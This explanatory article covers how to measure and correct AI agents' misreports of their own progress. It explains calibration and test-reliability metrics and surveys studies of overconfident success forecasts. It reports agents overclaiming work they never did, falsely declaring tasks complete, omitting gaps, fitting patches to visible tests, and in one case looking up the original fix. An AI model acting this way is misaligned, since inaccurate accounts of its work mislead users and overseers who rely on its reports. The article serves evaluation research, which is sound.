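# Detecting and correcting bias in AI agents' reports of their own progress

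## Progress reports and how they can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. After receiving an instruction, it alternates between calling tools and reading their results until it stops. A run is one such attempt, from instruction to stop, and its transcript is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. A progress report is any statement by the agent of how far the task has got, such as a percentage, a list of finished parts or the word "done". Agents make these reports during a run and nearly always at the end.

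Progress reports can be wrong, often in a consistent direction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. True progress is how much of the task is done according to a check that does not rely on the agent's word. Anyone who depends on an agent has to estimate how far its report is from its true progress, usually without the time to run the check.

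### Who acts on a progress report

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and context and ends the run, though the model's output often determines when that happens. In the loop that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness keeps going as long as the model's output contains tool calls. The first output without one ends the loop, and its text becomes the result. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for the Copilot command-line agent, where the software executes tools and the model determines when to stop. Copilot has two end signals. One fires whenever the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. The other means that the model has assessed the task as complete, and it appears only if the model emits it, which in ordinary chat it may never do. If this second signal is missing in unattended use, the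 harness inserts a message that the task is not finished and restarts the loop. Even then, the run normally ends when the model declares the task complete.

Many agent frameworks let the model signal whether to continue or stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined where this signal comes from in seventeen widely used frameworks. In thirteen the model generates it, in three the framework computes it from structured state or a counter, and for one the documentation was unclear. They chose the frameworks for coverage and did not sample them, so these counts do not estimate prevalence. One framework, CAMEL, ends its loop when a fixed phrase appears in the generated text. Separately, Wang and colleagues read the source code of five programs that run inside deployed products. In one of these, OpenHands, a reply that contains text but no tool call sets the run's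 status to "finished", although the software has a different status for a stuck agent. An agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task and replies only with text is therefore recorded as finished.

In one run that Wang and colleagues recorded, the model had to repair a customer's mobile connection until it reached at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second when the model called the function that means "done", and the software stopped with the customer's problem unsolved.

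Other readers of progress reports also see little beyond the last message. Sometimes the system is designed that way. Anthropic notes that when one Claude agent hands part of its work to another, it gets back only the final response and never sees how the second agent reached it. There is less evidence about human readers. Recoleta, a site that summarises research papers, describes a study of people using the coding agent Cline, which concluded that developers focus more on the final output than on the process. The finding is plausible, but the study appears to have had only four participants, so it is weak evidence.

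### Four kinds of report

Suppose a company tells an agent to read twenty supplier contracts and list the ones that expire this year. In a single run, the agent can make four different kinds of statements about its progress.

After eight contracts, the agent might report that it is 40% done, or that it is still reading and has not begun to write. This kind of report gives a percentage or a stage, and it is accurate if it matches the state of the work at that moment. Wang and colleagues use four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but more to do, and nothing left to do. True progress on such a scale can fall as well as rise. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated rooms, uses the task of putting a key on a table. Picking up the key is progress, but dropping it before reaching the table is a regression,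 and an accurate agent should report it as one.

At the same point, or before it opens the first file, the agent might give a 90% chance that the list will be correct. This is a success forecast, an agent's stated probability that a run will succeed or has succeeded. If the list turns out wrong, the forecast may still have been reasonable, since it allowed a 10% chance of failure. To tell whether the agent's forecasts are reliable, we have to compare many of them with the outcomes.

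The agent then claims to be done, reporting that "the list is complete." Somebody can check this independently by comparing the list with the contracts. If the list is missing a contract that expires in October, the agent has made a false completion claim, a statement that the task is done when an independent check shows it is not.

Finally, the agent may report what it did, for instance that it read all twenty contracts. This kind of report can be checked against the transcript. If the transcript shows that the agent opened only fourteen, the report is an overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work the agent did not do, regardless of the agent's intentions or whether its output is correct.

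A false completion claim can occur without an overclaim, and an overclaim without a false completion claim. If the six unopened contracts all run until 2031, the agent's list is right even though its account of the work is false. The agent may instead have opened all twenty and overlooked a clause, which would make its account true but its claim to be done false. A buyer who spot-checks only the list will miss the first failure, and so will have no warning that the agent may skip contracts in the next batch, where the unread ones may matter.

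### Bias, noise, omission and missing reports

Reporting bias is the average of reported progress minus true progress over many runs. With *r* for the reported value, *p* for the true one and *n* runs:

reporting bias = (1/*n*) × Σ (*r* − *p*)

A positive value means overstatement and a negative one understatement. Random error, or noise, is the scatter of the individual errors around that average. Consider two invented agents, with four runs each:

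| Run | Agent A: reported | Agent A: true | Agent A: error | Agent B: reported | Agent B: true | Agent B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | +40 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | −40 | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | +20 | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | −20 | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 | 80% | 60% | +20 |

Agent A's reports are unbiased but too inaccurate to be useful. They are off by 30 points in a typical run, and the highest report comes from the run that had made the least progress. Agent B always overstates its progress by 20 points, so anyone who knows this can subtract 20 to get the exact answer. The mean squared error accounts for both kinds of fault, since it equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. It is 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 for Agent A and 400 + 0 = 400 for Agent B. Real agents have some bias and some variance.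 An agent that understates its progress in the middle of a task and overstates it at the end may look unbiased overall because its average error is near zero, so it is worth computing the bias separately for each stage.

The same arithmetic works for claims of completion if "done" counts as 1 and "not done" as 0. If an agent falsely claims completion in three of ten runs and reports finished work as unfinished in another, its bias is (3 − 1)/10, or +20 percentage points, although four of its reports are wrong.

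The average leaves out some failures, such as omissions, in which the agent delivers a report that doesn't mention a gap. In the contract example, the agent delivers its list without disclosing that it left six files unopened or claiming that it read them. Smyth and colleagues count omissions separately from overclaims and from admissions, in which the agent discloses the gap. An omission does about as much damage as a false statement when the reader assumes that the agent would have mentioned any problems.

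A missing report is a different error, in which the agent should have reported but didn't. Wang and colleagues call this "omission", so comparing results that use the word requires care. In their example, a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants, and the agent must end each reply with a tag naming the current stage. Once it has moved the meeting, it should use the tag for "something done, more to do". The report is missing if the agent leaves out the tag or sends the notifications straight away instead of reporting. It is malformed if part of the tag's syntax is missing. It is well formed but wrong if the tag marks the task as complete, because the participants haven't been notified yet.

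Only the last of these is a wrong report whose error has a size and a direction. Counting the others with it can badly distort the results. One model in the same study, gpt-6-astra, wrapped every reply in an extra layer of formatting, and a strict parser scored it at 0% correct at every stage. With the wrapper removed, its reports before acting were 99.6% correct. A harness that cannot read the tag cannot use these accurate reports, but the fix is to change the parser and is unrelated to the model's honesty or judgement.

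Dropping the missing reports from the calculation is not safe either. If an agent reports accurately on six runs and sends no report on four that went wrong, its bias over the delivered reports is zero, but its user has not been told about the failures.

### Misjudging and misreporting

A wrong report can arise in two places. The agent may misjudge the state of the work and pass on its mistake faithfully, or it may judge the state correctly and report something else. If true progress is 60%, the agent's own estimate is 80% and its report is 90%, then the error of 30 points splits into 20 points of misjudging and 10 of misreporting:

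report − truth = (estimate − truth) + (report − estimate)

Researchers on software projects had already made this distinction for human managers before there were agents. Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, proposed a two-stage model. As Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) describe it in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, a manager first makes errors in judging the project's true status and then slants the status as perceived. In a closely related model, *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015), "error" is the fallible judgement, "bias" is the slant and "distortion" is their combined effect. Reporting bias as defined above is the average distortion, so it is broader than "bias" in that literature. The work behind the two-stage model also produced an often-repeated estimate that managers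 slant 60% of status reports on high-risk projects, twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. This estimate rests on a simulation, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

A researcher can ask a human manager in private what she thought the status was, but a language model's own estimate is hard to get at. Some honesty benchmarks, as Smyth and colleagues note, first elicit a belief from the model and then pressure it to contradict that belief, which at least gives two statements to compare. Their own test has no such step. An overclaim in their data establishes that the contrary evidence was in the agent's context, but their definition deliberately leaves open whether the model took account of that evidence when it wrote the final message.

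In other settings, misjudgment is the more natural explanation for an inaccurate report. Yang and colleagues make some of their agents' actions fail without an error message. For example, a door does not open, and the agent must notice this from the next image and the accompanying list of object states. An agent that reports progress after such a failure may well have missed it.

A third possibility is that the agent and the checker mean different things by "complete". Wang and colleagues took an unfinished task, withdrew a tool the agent needed and, at the same time, assigned the remaining step to another system. Across nine deployed models, the share of false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the state of the task was the same. They do not explain the rise in terms of the models' internals. The models may have used the completion tag to mean "my part is over", in which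 case they neither misjudged the task nor concealed their judgement.

Whether an error comes from an agent misjudging its work or misreporting what it knows doesn't matter much for deciding how far to believe a report, since the total error misleads the reader whatever its source. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. Making an agent run the tests before it reports should help if it has been misjudging its work, but it will do little if the agent already has the failing results and reports success anyway.

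### Scoring success forecasts

Forecasts need their own measures, such as calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast event happens. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of success for each of ten runs and six succeed, the gap is 30 percentage points. Ten runs is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If each run really had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, six or fewer would succeed in only about one in eighty sets of ten runs.

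Expected calibration error extends this to forecasts of different sizes. It groups similar forecasts, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Suppose the same agent also gave ten forecasts of 30%, and four of those runs succeeded. The agent was underconfident by 10 points in that group. Combined with the earlier 30-point gap, this gives an expected calibration error of (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points. The bias is only +10 points because it keeps the signs. The average forecast was 60%, and half of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error also depends somewhat on the borders between groups, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

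The Brier score can be calculated without grouping forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the ten forecasts of 90% with six successes score (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forecasting 60% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24.

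It would also have been no help in picking out the four failures. Discrimination is how well reports separate successful runs from failed ones, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Suppose three successful runs had forecasts of 95%, 90% and 80%, and two failed runs had 85% and 70%. The successful run has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none, so an agent that gives every run the same forecast gets 0.5.

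An agent can therefore be badly calibrated and still discriminate perfectly between its successes and failures. If it gives every success 99% confidence and every failure 95%, it is very overconfident but has an AUROC of 1. Its user could check everything below 97% and catch every failure. Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this in eight multimodal models. Overconfidence was widespread, but the models' stated confidence still partly separated right judgements from wrong ones. They take this as some support for using an agent's confidence to choose which work a human should verify.

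An AUROC computed over a mixed set of tasks can overstate how well an agent judges its own runs, though. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, an agent that only recognises the hard ones will score well, even though it may be unable to tell which of two runs at the same task went wrong.

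## Deciding how much of a task was really done

Any error in the figure for true progress becomes an error in the measured bias. Whoever builds the check has to choose what evidence to use and how to turn it into a number, and then find out how often the check is wrong.

### Sources of independent evidence

When a task leaves its result in a database, a file system or a simulator, a check can compare the final state with what the task required. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The agent can meet them in any order, so an unusual route still gets full credit. A language model judges the few requirements that can't be read off the state, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering yes-or-no questions that contribute 11.53% of the total score. Wang and colleagues also check the state, after replaying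 the agent's actions, and EmbodiedMonitor tests conditions on the objects in its rooms. This method covers only the parts of the state that somebody thought to check. If an agent books the right flight and also cancels another passenger's, a check for the reservation alone will pass it.

Code is usually checked with hidden tests. Much of the evidence below comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that give an agent a problem reported in an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The agent must produce a patch, a proposed change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests, both hidden from the agent. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others, called regression tests, pass both before and after a good fix, so a failure shows that the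 patch broke something else.

Hiding the tests matters because an agent can fit its work to any test it can see. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes an experiment that gave two models automatically generated tests. Among first patches that passed these visible tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o failed the hidden evaluation. After the models revised their patches using the visible results, more patches passed the visible tests, but the share of those that failed the hidden evaluation rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. An agent's report that "all tests pass" is therefore not an independent check if the agent worked towards those tests.

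Many tasks have no tests, but a checker can split the instruction into conditions that are each either met or not. For the supplier contracts, the conditions might be that the list names every contract expiring this year, names no others and gives the right dates. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) ties each condition to a quotation from the task text, which guards against requirements that the user never stated. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team graded web pages with checklists averaging 25.9 items. Human graders also agreed more when they used the checklists, partly because the checklists countered their tendency to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

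None of these methods can establish whether the agent read all twenty contracts. To check that, someone has to go through the transcript and count the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues do, or the commands it ran. Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent used its contents, so the count gives an upper limit on what it read. The transcript can also change how a good result should be interpreted. In 28.57% of runs on three versions of SWE-bench, one of the Qwen Team's models passed the tests but also showed suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. The copied code may well work, so someone who only wants the fix can count such a task as done. It should not count as a success when estimating how well the agent will do on a new problem.

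Expert grading can cover requirements that nobody wrote down, but it is slow and experts disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches, mixed with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted (a PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review). The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. If an agent had submitted the same patches and reported 100%, it would seem to have overstated its progress by 10 points, even though the projects had accepted the work. Graders should therefore also score some work known to be finished, to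 show where the top of their scale lies.

A sensible compromise is to apply a quick check to every run and have experts review a random sample. The experts' reviews also provide the error rates needed to correct the quick check's results.

### What "percent done" counts

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on the command line, gives each subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ₖ. Progress is the weighted average:

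progress = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

The items in a task are weighted equally by default, with more weight on the final goal where needed. The choice of weights can change whether a progress report counts as too low or too high. Suppose an agent has finished 8 of 10 items, but the last two take half the effort. It is 80% done if the items are weighted equally and 50% done if they are weighted by effort. If it reports 70%, the report is 10 points too low by the first measure and 20 points too high by the second.

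Effort is the better scale for someone who wants to know when the agent will finish. Someone who may have to use the unfinished result needs to know whether the important parts are there, and for that purpose *Beyond pass@1* (2026) weights subtasks by how critical they are. The checker should tell the agent which scale it is using, or part of the measured bias will come from the two defining progress differently. The checker should also fix the weights before seeing any reports, since choosing them afterwards can produce almost any bias.

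Weighting all conditions equally overstates progress when some of them hold before the agent starts. If a coding task has 5 tests for the fix and 95 regression tests, an agent that has not touched the code passes 95 of the 100. Progress should be the share of the 5 fix tests that pass, with any regression failure recorded as damage.

### Progress that is lost again

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) computes the share of subgoals that hold after each step of a web task, so that progress falls if the agent overwrites a valid input or leaves a correct page. Evaluators should compare an agent's report with the state of the task at the time of the report. If an agent fills in all five fields of a form, clears two by mistake and then reports that it is done, its true progress is 60%.

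Giving credit for every condition the agent has ever met would hide cases where it later undid its work. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) constructed pairs of runs with the same conditions met at the end and the same share of the work due to the agent. In each pair, one run was honest and the other aimed for a higher score. A scoring rule that counted past milestones rated the second run 0.252 higher on average and caught none of the 14 cases in which the agent had reversed earlier work. There were only 15 pairs, all designed to exploit the rule, so the result shows how wrong such a rule can be but doesn't estimate its error on ordinary runs.

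Counting steps is an even worse measure, because nobody knows in advance how many a task will take. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a coding model increased its average run from 46.6 turns to 83.1, while its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose much less, from 64.0% to 70.4%. The agent used some of the extra turns for checking, and the share of runs in which it reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Forty turns would have been 86% of an average run before training and 48% afterwards. An agent stuck in a loop also adds steps without making progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) suggests checking the state repeatedly, which shows whether progress is continuing, has stalled or has been lost.

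### Correcting for errors in the check

A check can pass unfinished work and fail finished work. If we know how often it does each, we can correct the overall pass rate. Suppose that tests pass 60% of a model's runs. Suppose also that they wrongly pass 20% of unfinished runs and wrongly fail 5% of finished ones, which means that they pass the other 95%. Writing *t* for the true completion rate, the passes come from finished and unfinished runs:

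0.60 = 0.95*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*)

*t* = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.53

If 160 of 300 runs were actually finished, and the tests passed 152 of those and 28 of the 140 unfinished ones, the pass rate would be 60% (180 runs), but the true completion rate would be about 53%. A model that claimed to be done in 65% of its runs would then be overstating its completion rate by 12 points, but comparing its claims with the raw test results would show a gap of only 5.

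This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automatic grading of language models and estimates the two error rates from cases with known answers. Small samples of such cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 20% came from 10 wrong passes among 50 unfinished runs, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The model's overstatement would then be between 7 and 21 points, even if the other figures were exact.

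The correction also gets less stable as the check gets weaker. In the example, an error of one point in the pass rate shifts the answer by 1.3 points. If the tests passed 60% of finished runs and 50% of unfinished ones, the same error would shift it by 10 points. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when a check is equally likely to pass finished and unfinished work, because the denominator is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes another breakdown, in which an automatic judge of transaction agents flagged no failures. Recovering the true failure rate from that zero requires independent human labels. The same paper warns that error rates measured on single conditions don't apply to whole runs.

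Applying a check's error rates on one model's work to another model's is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the check errs equally often on both. A stronger model's unfinished work may contain subtler faults that the tests would miss more often. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, several methods for spotting bad patches did worse on 1,988 patches from a repair tool with a different mix of errors.

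An average error rate can also hide a few tasks with broken checks. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checks written by language models, found that 87.9–96.0% of each model's wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every answer to their task. Running each check on a known good solution would expose these faulty checks. Repairing or dropping the affected tasks makes more sense than spreading their errors over all the others.

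### How reliable coding tests are

Several groups have run stricter tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The PatchDiff audit ran all of the projects' own tests, whereas SWE-bench had run only some of them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) and *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests.

| Stricter check | Patches that had passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, all of the projects' tests | 877 | 68 (8%) |
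| SWE-ABS, strengthened tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |
| UTBoost, 23 weakly tested tasks in SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| UTBoost, 26 weakly tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 92 (16%) |

The *UTBoost* figures cover only tasks already found to have weak tests, so they are too high for the benchmarks as a whole. Stricter tests can also be wrong. *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of 500 tasks required details of the original human fix, and then corrected them. It also inspected 100 rejected patches by hand, and attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes. PatchDiff flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the original fixes. Of the 77 examined, 22 were judged wrong and 4 right, and 51 could not be decided.

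These percentages are shares of passing patches, so they can't be used in the correction formula, which needs the share of unfinished runs that wrongly pass. In the example with 300 runs, 28 of the 180 passes were wrong, or 16%, but the tests wrongly passed 20% of unfinished runs.

METR's maintainers applied a higher standard than passing the tests, and would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency on human patches. They rejected some working code for poor style. An agent that submits such a patch may be right to say it fixed the bug, but would be wrong to say the patch is ready to merge.

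Tests also fail some good work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions missing from the description. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it. But when METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

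OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and that engineers found 249. Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 27 of 82 official checks in Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one when researchers ran test cases through them. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 checks accepted a defective output.

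VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports error rates that the company Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro, using a language model to judge correctness. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For another benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. If a model claims success in 70% of its runs and the tests pass 60%, it seems to overstate its success by 10 points. With the SWE-bench Pro error rates, however, the true completion rate is (0.60 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085) = 76%, so the model understates its success by 6 points. With the DeepSWE rates, the correction is less than a point, and the model still overstates its success by about 9 points.

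## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

The simplest way to get a success forecast is to ask for one. The answer can change by tens of percentage points depending on the timing and wording of the question, whether the working agent or a fresh copy of the model answers it, and what the answerer may see. In one experiment on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of the tasks, while its average forecast was 64% before the work, 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% at the end.

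### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran that experiment on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines in 4.1 files on average. Three models attempted every task. Fresh copies of the same model made the forecasts, and they could read files but not change them or run code. Before the work, a copy saw the task description and the project's code. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch applied to the code.

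The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Time of the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
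| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Every average forecast but one is too high. The individual errors also lean toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful runs were below 30%.

If Datacurve's estimates of the error rates in SWE-bench Pro's tests are right, the true success rates would be about 39%, 20% and 27%, and the overstatement would change by at most four points. Wrongly graded patches also pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. If the grading errors are unrelated to the forecasts, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 for forecasts made after the work would be about 0.61 with correct grading, which is still poor.

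For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary forecasts made afterwards, although the later ones drew on more information. The differences are too small to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and the intervals for Claude overlap almost as much. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the copy asked beforehand gave 45% because the agent would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. The copy that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

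Extra information did not consistently reduce the error in agents' forecasts of how long a programming task would take them, either. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked for these forecasts, showing agents first only the task, then its documentation as well, and finally a sandbox with tools.

### The fall in confidence during the work

Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but the fall did little to show which runs would fail. At every checkpoint, the average forecasts for successful and failed runs were within five points of each other. Claude's forecasts even fell a little more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A user who stopped the runs with the lowest forecasts would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed about as often as runs that were going to fail.

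At the halfway mark, Claude overstated its chances of success by ten points on average. By the 75% mark, its average forecast was 17%, ten points below its true success rate. The average must have been correct at some point in between, but Claude's AUROC was 0.52 at both marks, so even an unbiased forecast would have been nearly useless for picking out failures.

Kaddour and colleagues did not test why confidence falls. The copy may lower its estimate because of errors and missing parts, which a half-finished run contains whether or not it will succeed. Most of these no longer appear in the finished patch, which would explain why Claude's average then jumped back to 61%.

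### Asking the agent that does the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked agents to forecast their own success as they worked. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a new forecast after every call. All of them were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, the opposite of what happened with Claude Opus 4.5 above. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination dropped below its starting level. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

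The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so their results don't show that working agents gain confidence and fresh copies lose it. Kaddour and colleagues told the copy to look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues told the agent at the start that 70 tool calls were more than it needed, and later told it how many it had used. Yang and colleagues found that agents acting in simulated rooms, which also make their own forecasts, start out optimistic and then lower their forecasts towards the actual result.

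Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how a model's rating of a patch depends on whether the patch appears as its own work. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated how likely the patches were to be correct on a ten-point scale. When a model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, the ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model gave the rating in the next turn, and 0.99 when it saw the same patch in a new conversation, presented as a user's. Ratings in the original conversation were inflated mainly for incorrect patches. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias seems to come from having the work in the model's own turns.

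A fresh copy is therefore the better reviewer if it sees the same evidence, but it probably won't reach an AUROC of 0.99. The forecasters in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were also fresh copies, and their ordinary forecasts after the work had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Khullar and colleagues used shorter tasks, in which the model received the relevant files and wrote the whole patch in a single step.

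Asking a different model does not reliably fix overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. When Kaddour and colleagues counted any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, the predictions that three models made before the work agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

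### When the last step gives the best forecast

An agent sees things while working that a reviewer of the finished product does not, which makes its final forecast valuable in some tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step while they searched the web to answer hard questions. The average AUROC of these forecasts was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, but reached 0.85 at the last step. Average confidence was still far too high, at 77% halfway and 65% at the end, compared with a success rate of 31%.

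Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On one of their three benchmarks, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. A forecast made halfway through a run often concerns a line of search that the agent later drops. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch direction less, the halfway AUROC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Asking for the forecast in a separate call to the model instead of alongside the tool call did not change the pattern.

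For web research, asking the agent at the end of a run is more useful than asking halfway through. Of the runs with a final confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, and this cutoff caught 46% of all failures. A 90% cutoff caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Applied halfway through, the 90% cutoff flagged nearly every run, and 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely more than the 62% that failed overall.

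Kaddour and colleagues probably got weak results from forecasts made after the work because failure was harder to see in their tasks. An agent that has found no page matching all the clues in a question has direct evidence that its answer may be wrong, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a hidden test. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) supports this explanation. Its four models averaged an AUROC of about 0.90 on science tasks in a simulated world, but only 0.72 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks where a failed run looks clean. However, they scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasts after coding work are not always as poor as they were on SWE-bench Pro.

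### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The usual question after the work is done is whether the patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the copy to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability. This lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52, because the copy took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7.

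In one task, the agent had to make a library website return a missing identifier. Its patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

Part of the gain may just be general pessimism. When most runs fail, lowering every forecast by the same amount improves calibration without identifying any bad patches. This happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose forecasts fell by 11 points on successful runs and 12 on failed ones. Recalibration would have corrected those forecasts better and with less computation. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that the search for bugs found real faults. With 100 tasks,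 however, neither model's difference between successes and failures is statistically significant.

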